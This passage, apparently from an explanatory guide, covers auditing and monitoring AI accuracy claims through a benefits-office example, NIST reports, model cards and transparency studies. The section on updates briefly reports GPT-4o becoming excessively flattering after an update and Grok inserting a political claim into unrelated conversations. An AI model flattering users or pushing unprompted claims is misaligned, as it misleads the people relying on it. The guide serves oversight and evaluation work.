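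The method protects against a biased judge. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested it on 568 conversations. Experts had found unsafe behaviour in 52.5% of them, while an AI judge flagged 65.5%. With expert labels for only 100 conversations, the corrected intervals contained the true figure as often as they should, while intervals based on the judge alone contained it far less often.

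The method still needs a random sample, so answers that users complained about can't replace the 200. It also adds little to good stratification. After Liu and colleagues sorted answers into ten groups by score, the best fixed linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Both methods use the same scores, so the office can choose whichever is easier to run.

### Detecting drift

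An audit takes time, and accuracy may fall between audits. *Drift* is a change over time in the data a system receives or in how well it performs. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue for separate statistical tests for these two kinds of change, since data can change without hurting performance. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch.

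#### Control charts

A *control chart* plots one figure over time between limits that it should rarely cross by chance. The system normally flags 12.2% of files. With 2,500 files a week, the standard error is 0.65 percentage points, so the usual limits, three standard errors either side of the normal rate, are 10.2% and 14.2%. The office should instead base the limits on the variation in past weeks, which may be greater than this calculation assumes because similar files arrive together.

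The flag rate can stay inside the limits even when recall has fallen. If recall fell from 92% to 80%, the system would flag 60 fewer files a month and the flag rate would drop to 11.6%, but the chart would signal the drop in only about one week in 60. Charts of flags are good at catching sudden faults, such as a broken scanner, but detecting a moderate loss of recall requires labelled files.

#### Comparing inputs

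The office can also compare incoming files with those from the original test. If the share of handwritten files rises from 20% to 35%, and the system still catches 98% of incomplete typed files and 68% of handwritten ones, its expected recall falls from 92% to 87.5%.

Estimating how much a change in the inputs would lower accuracy is more useful than testing whether the change is statistically significant. With 10,000 files in each month, a rise of 1.2 percentage points in the share of handwritten files would be significant but would lower recall by only 0.4 points. Comparing inputs also can't detect a change in the rules, such as accepting bank statements in place of payslips, because the files look the same.

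#### False alarms

Limits of three standard errors give a false alarm about 0.3% of the time. A chart updated weekly therefore has a 13% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and an office with 20 independent weekly charts has a 94% chance. With ordinary 95% intervals, a single weekly chart would have a 93% chance. Staff who investigate too many false alarms will start to ignore real alarms.

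Merad and colleagues recommend a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that all contain the true values with, say, 95% probability, however many times someone looks. The office can then check after every batch without accumulating false alarms. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones, so confirming a real decline takes longer. Combining human labels with an automatic judge partly offsets this delay.

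#### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The office discovers many misses only when claims stall, so the newest files seem to have the fewest misses. It should group misses by the date the system read the file and compare groups of the same age. If the office normally finds 60% of misses within a month, 12 known misses among month-old files suggest a total of about 20. This estimate is reliable only while misses take the same amount of time to find.

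The office never learns the outcome of some errors, for example when an applicant gives up. An audit is then the only direct evidence. If the system's confidence figures are calibrated, their average can serve as a rough estimate of accuracy in place of an audit. But drift that lowers accuracy can also ruin calibration, so this estimate is least reliable when accuracy is falling. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) adds that steady overall accuracy can hide a decline for one ethnic group, so an audit should include enough people from each group to reveal it.

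#### Outcomes that the system changes

A correct flag can look wrong after the office acts on it. Suppose the system flags a missing payslip, the office writes to the applicant, and the applicant sends it. The file is then complete by the time a caseworker opens it, and anyone who judges the flag by the current file would count it as a false positive. This is another reason to label the file as it was when the system read it.

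If caseworkers trust the system and skim the files it doesn't flag, they will overlook the gaps it missed, and its recall will appear to improve. Retraining the system on their decisions would then train it to treat those files as complete. Files from the random audit are safer for retraining because someone has read them carefully.

### When an update calls for a new test

Retesting on the labelled files makes sense after any change that could alter an output, even one the vendor calls minor. Ezell and colleagues describe two incidents that followed such changes. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI said that the changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination, which is a reason to test the complete release. In May 2025 an edit to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok caused it to bring up a political claim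 about South Africa in unrelated conversations.

An update can change which applicants get errors without changing the accuracy score, for instance by correcting 20 of the office's 600 test files and breaking 20 others. The office should therefore also list the files whose results changed and look for a pattern, such as whether most of the newly broken ones are handwritten. A test of this size also misses small declines in accuracy. When the two versions give different results on 5% of the files, the margin of error on the change in accuracy is about 1.8 percentage points.

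Some vendors update hosted models without telling customers. An office can detect these updates with little effort by running the same 50 files every week. If the system normally gives identical output for identical input, any difference means something has changed. After an update, the office should restart its control charts, because the old limits were based on the previous system.

An office that retrains its own system has to decide how often. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* warns that too much retraining can make a model unstable, while too little lets its performance decay. Each retrained version also has to be tested as a new system, so it makes sense to hold off on retraining until an audit shows a meaningful drop in performance.

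### What practitioners told NIST

There is no agreed standard for most of this work. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4, published in March), set out what practitioners find difficult. They divide monitoring into six kinds:

| Kind of monitoring | NIST's question | Example at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Monthly audit of unflagged files |
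| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Hours when scans fail to upload |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | How often caseworkers override flags |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Forged documents designed to fool the system |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Whether logs are kept for long enough |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether more people give up their claims |

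NIST staff held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal agencies, one for outside experts and a larger one for members of NIST's AI Consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the comments and excerpts by theme. The publication reports over 250 attendees, but its figures for the three events add up to 216.

Participants' most general complaint was that monitoring methods and tools lack trusted standards. One said that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". For functionality, they said it was difficult to detect drift, set baselines and thresholds, and obtain good ground truth. Others said that logs were scattered across many machines, and that they couldn't see how outside applications used data.

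Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, while security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected how people and systems affect each other. The sample can't establish that, because most attendees were already interested in monitoring, and NIST chose the papers partly from their suggestions.

Some of the barriers are practical rather than statistical. Participants said that companies have few incentives to report incidents, that monitoring is expensive, and that qualified staff are hard to find. One said that an organisation can take months to approve a field study. Participants also didn't know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

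NIST AI 800-4 collects problems without prescribing solutions, so an organisation can't comply with it or cite it as proof of good monitoring. The questions it leaves open include who should do the monitoring, how often, and what should trigger a new evaluation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* gives a reasonable answer to the last two by recommending reviews on a fixed schedule, such as weekly or monthly, and an extra review after any incident, sudden change in performance or system update.

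## Writing and checking a performance statement

After ten months of audits, the benefits office knows more about the file checker than the vendor did when it advertised 92% accuracy. The office now needs to record what it has learned in a form that a new caseworker or an outside auditor can use.

### A statement for the benefits office

The vendor's claim is one line:

> The system is 92% accurate.

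The office's statement could fit on a page. The last column separates figures from the vendor's test, projections and figures observed in use.

| Item | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Flags applications with papers missing, so that caseworkers can write to applicants early | Office |
| Limits of use | Doesn't judge eligibility; caseworkers check any file it can't read | Office |
| Version and settings | Model 2.3, flagging cut-off 50%, scanner software 7.1 | Office |
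| Test data | 500 files, half incomplete and a fifth handwritten; at the office, 5% of 10,000 monthly applications are incomplete | Vendor's test; office records |
| Flags that are right | 460 of 1,220 a month (38%) | Observed: caseworkers open every flagged file |
| Incomplete files caught | Between 86% and 96%; the system misses about 18 to 75 a month | Observed: random checks of 2,000 unflagged files |
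| Typed and handwritten files | Catches 196 of 200 incomplete typed files (98%) and 34 of 50 handwritten ones (68%, range 54% to 79%) | Vendor's test |
| Applicants writing in a second language | Not known; the test had only about 25 incomplete files from them | Vendor's test |
| If handwritten files rise from 20% to 35% | Recall falls from 92% to about 87.5% | Projection |
| Confidence shown on each flag | A flag marked 90% is right about 32% of the time here | Projection |
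| Known fault | The system missed payslips scanned upside down; the scanner now rotates pages | Observed: error log |
| Worst case | Nobody notices a missing payslip until the claim stalls six weeks later, and rent money is late | Office |
| Renewal | Staff check 200 unflagged files a month, retest on 600 labelled files after any update, and investigate if the weekly flag rate leaves 10.2% to 14.2% | Office |

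The statement leaves out overall accuracy because a program that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate. It gives precision because false flags make work for caseworkers and worry applicants, and recall because each miss can delay someone's payment.

The vendor's claim was true, and the office's range for recall includes 92%. But nobody could have worked out from the claim that five in eight flags would be wrong.

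Before launch, the office had only a projected precision of 30% to 51%. The monthly count has since replaced it. The confidence row is still a projection that assumes only prevalence differs from the vendor's test. It is probably the weakest row in the statement, but it is easy to fix. Caseworkers already open every flagged file, so the office can count how often flags marked around 90% are right.

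If the office changed the scanner setting partway through the ten months of checks, the recall figure combines results from two slightly different set-ups, and the statement should give the date of the change.

Good local results don't prove that the vendor's test predicts performance elsewhere, as the second benefits office found when it measured 74% accuracy in its own sample. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) illustrates this with an invented audit of a firm's AI research tool. One claim about the tool passes, another fails, and the link between the developer's benchmark score and local errors stays unresolved because one system isn't enough to establish it.

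### Model cards, system cards and instructions for use

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed *model cards* in 2019. *MetaGAI* (2026) describes these as structured summaries of a trained model's intended use, evaluation, performance and limitations. Also in 2019, Arnold and colleagues proposed FactSheets, in which a supplier describes a whole AI service. *EvalCards* (2025) treats that scope as a weakness for reporting on general-purpose models, because a service can combine several models, which mixes up the evidence about each one. That objection is fair when comparing models, but the benefits office bought a service that includes a cut-off and a scanner, so it needs figures for the whole service.

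When developers release a large model, they now often publish a longer *system card* with results from many tests of its capabilities and risks. For a buyer of a high-risk system in the EU, the most important document will be the instructions for use, where the AI Act requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy.

NIST is trying to standardise the voluntary documents. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a July draft, offer a template for documenting a model, with eight main fields. Only the field that identifies the model is required. Intended use and evaluation are both optional, so a developer could follow the basic template without giving any accuracy figures.

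The draft lets anyone write a *profile*, an add-on that makes optional fields compulsory for a particular use, and NIST supplies a more detailed default one. A group of benefits offices could write a profile that requires evaluation results and then buy only from vendors who follow it. The draft covers models and data sets but not complete systems, because NIST considers documentation practices for systems less mature. A vendor could therefore complete every field without mentioning the cut-off.

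### What the documents leave out

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test, and 93.9% lacked the temperature setting. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings, while outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of them.

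They also found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because their main source of benchmark descriptions covered just 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Some of the documentation missing from their database may be in the original papers.

Readers can rarely check a score against another party's result, because only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of the 181 groups. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the threshold is the same however many questions a test has.

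*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. The fall is hard to interpret because 55 of the indicators were new, others had become stricter, and only seven companies submitted their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. The 2025 results are still useful here because they show that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers can't tell how much of a model's test score comes from questions it saw in training.

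The three highest scorers, IBM (95), Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers, although one company declined to take part, saying this kind of transparency doesn't suit firms that sell to businesses.

Smaller audits show which subjects developers tend to skip:

- *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Over 90% included evaluation metrics, but only about 60% named uses for which the model is unsuitable.
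- *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that 12 of 18 popular cards had some content on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.
- Puhlfürß (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, found that developers emphasise capability and reliability and overlook fairness, explainability and user autonomy.
- In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), a review of studies that evaluate AI for hiring, 21 of 28 reported results had no measure of variability.

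Agents may be even harder to document. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which relies on public information, predicts that gaps in developers' safety disclosures will persist without reporting requirements or coordinated industry effort.

A claim of "no loss of quality" needs particular care. Developers often make this claim about a compressed model, which is a smaller and cheaper version of the original. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audits 17 such claims, checking whether each test was large enough to detect the difference that the developer called negligible. A claim can fail this check and still be correct. The same check applies to the benefits office's own retest. With 600 files, its margin of error on a change in accuracy is about 1.8 points, so it couldn't support a claim that an update changed accuracy by less than one point. The auditors also had to correct themselves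 because one quotation they had recorded didn't appear in its source, so anyone relying on a quoted claim should find the original.

### Reporting advice from NIST and the international network

NIST announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The guide is voluntary and covers language model tests that software can run and score. NIST does not appear to have published a final version, and other measurement bodies were still citing the draft in July.

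Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, summarises the main reporting advice. Evaluators should give confidence intervals or standard errors and limit their claims to what the benchmark covers. They should also record whether the benchmark measures the quality of interest directly or is only a proxy for it.

NIST suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages, and treats releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. It also warns that an interval may leave out variation from prompt format or task conditions. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, the Princeton researchers say they want evaluators to report the worst outcomes too, and not to present a single run as proof that a model is reliable.

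A qualified claim can be short. The vendor could have written, "Model 2.3 correctly sorted 92% of 500 files (range 89% to 94%), half of them incomplete." That wouldn't give the office its precision, but anyone who knew the local prevalence could estimate it, since the vendor's two error rates were the same.

*Best Practice*, the July document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on NIST's draft and is written for outside evaluators. The network consists of measurement bodies in the European Union and nine countries, including the UK, the US, Japan and Kenya. Evaluators should record the model version, the company serving the model, the exact test code and every setting, and keep full logs of the model's answers and any AI judge's grades. The serving company matters because two companies can run the same model with different capabilities.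 Evaluators should also document whether the model's safeguards were on and report any signs that the model recognised the test.

Evaluators should also state how they combined repeated attempts. A "success rate" could mean the share of tasks an agent completed at least once in five runs or the share it completed in all five, and the two figures can differ widely.

The network also advises evaluators to keep the questions they use to adjust prompts and settings separate from those they use for the final score, so that they don't tune a system to the questions it will be scored on. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of questions for adjustment and 20% to 30% for the score, though it says the absolute number of questions matters more. Scoring on fewer questions makes the result less precise. If the final score came from only 100 questions of a 500-question benchmark, the margin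 of error around 92% would grow from 2.4 to 5.3 points.

An evaluator who follows all this advice will produce a result that others can check. But the network leaves out of its scope how to interpret results, which is the part buyers find hardest.

### Asking a third party to check

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose that outsiders check AI systems, much as financial auditors check a company's accounts because investors have reason to doubt the company's own word. They use "assurance" to mean checking how people built and ran a system as well as its results. Their prototype consists of a chart of who is responsible for what, a set of interview questions, a rubric and a report template. The assurer interviews everyone from senior managers to users, and collects data, code and test results. The rubric has four levels, from "lagging"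 to "industry-leading", with separate marks for process and outcome at each stage of the system's life.

The overall grade also has four levels. The lowest means the assurer didn't get enough access to judge, and the others range from falling short of basic expectations to meeting best practice. A separate grade for poor access is a good idea because it means an organisation can't get a clean report by withholding evidence that its system is weak.

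Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two systems. One tagged business documents at a large private firm, which had already shut it down. Interviews with four people there showed that managers had pushed for the project largely to show activity in AI. The system's designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The other system helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. One of the seven people interviewed, a user of the system, wanted to know how the model affected applicants but had no way to find out.

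These are useful discoveries, and an accuracy score would have revealed neither. But the researchers collected no data on how well either system performed, so the pilots didn't test whether an assurer can verify an accuracy claim. The researchers also interviewed six experts, recruited partly through their own contacts. Most thought the method sound, but one said several times that it was too high-level. One couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance. Part of the funding came through a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance and would gain from a new market for it.

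NIST has also started a voluntary program that tests outside developers' models on data they haven't seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the first phase accepts a limited number of models and tasks, and NIST has warned against reading too much into early results. Blind tests should reduce the problem of leaked test questions and provide the missing independent check, but they can't replace testing on a sample of the buyer's own files.

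### Whether anyone reads the statement

A caseworker with four minutes per file won't read a 13-row table, and a manager choosing between vendors may not either. Amironesei and Dunietz accept that long documents can overwhelm readers and that thorough ones are harder to keep current. An outdated statement can be worse than a short one, because readers may trust figures for a version that no longer exists.

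There is little evidence on what readers do with these documents. Reuel and colleagues interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff, and everyone in the policy group said that policymakers need clear conclusions because they have little time for technical detail. The researchers therefore built two views of the same record. One lists missing settings by name, while the other uses plain sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." One participant said it was "huge" how much time the tool saved, but the interviewers had built it themselves, and proper usability tests are still to come. *MetaGAI* cites a 2022 study in which interactive model cards helped users understand a model's behaviour better. None of these researchers followed buyers to see whether a better statement changes what they buy.

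The objection is a good reason to put the main result first. Above its table, the office could print the only two sentences most staff need: "About five flags in eight are wrong. The system probably misses between 18 and 75 incomplete files a month."

The rest of the table is for people with a specific question, such as an auditor or whoever has to decide on an update. Some of these readers won't have joined the office yet. In both of Kim and colleagues' pilots, staff had left and taken knowledge of earlier decisions with them, and one interviewee struggled to recall work from long before. Even if hardly anyone reads the page this year, it may later be the only record of why the office chose its cut-off.

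### Questions to ask about an accuracy claim

| Question | Sign that nobody has answered it |
|---|---|
| Accurate at what, and which errors does the figure count? | One overall percentage, with no recall or precision |
| Which version and settings did the testers use? | A product name with no version number or cut-off |
| How do the test cases differ from ours? | "Industry-standard data", with no prevalence or mix of cases |
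| Who decided which answers were right? | No mention of who labelled the cases, or an AI judge that nobody compared with people |
| How far off could the figure be? | A score to one decimal place, with no range or number of cases |
| For whom does it work worse? | "No significant difference between groups", with no case counts |
| Is it better than what we do now? | Comparisons only with other AI products |
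| What is the worst mistake it has made? | A warning that would fit any product, such as "AI can make errors" |
| How should we read its confidence in a single output? | Confidence figures that nobody has checked against results |
| Who else has checked the claim? | Every figure comes from the seller, who won't share results case by case |
| What has happened in use? | Every figure dates from before launch |
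| When will someone measure it again? | No date on the statement and nobody responsible for the next one |
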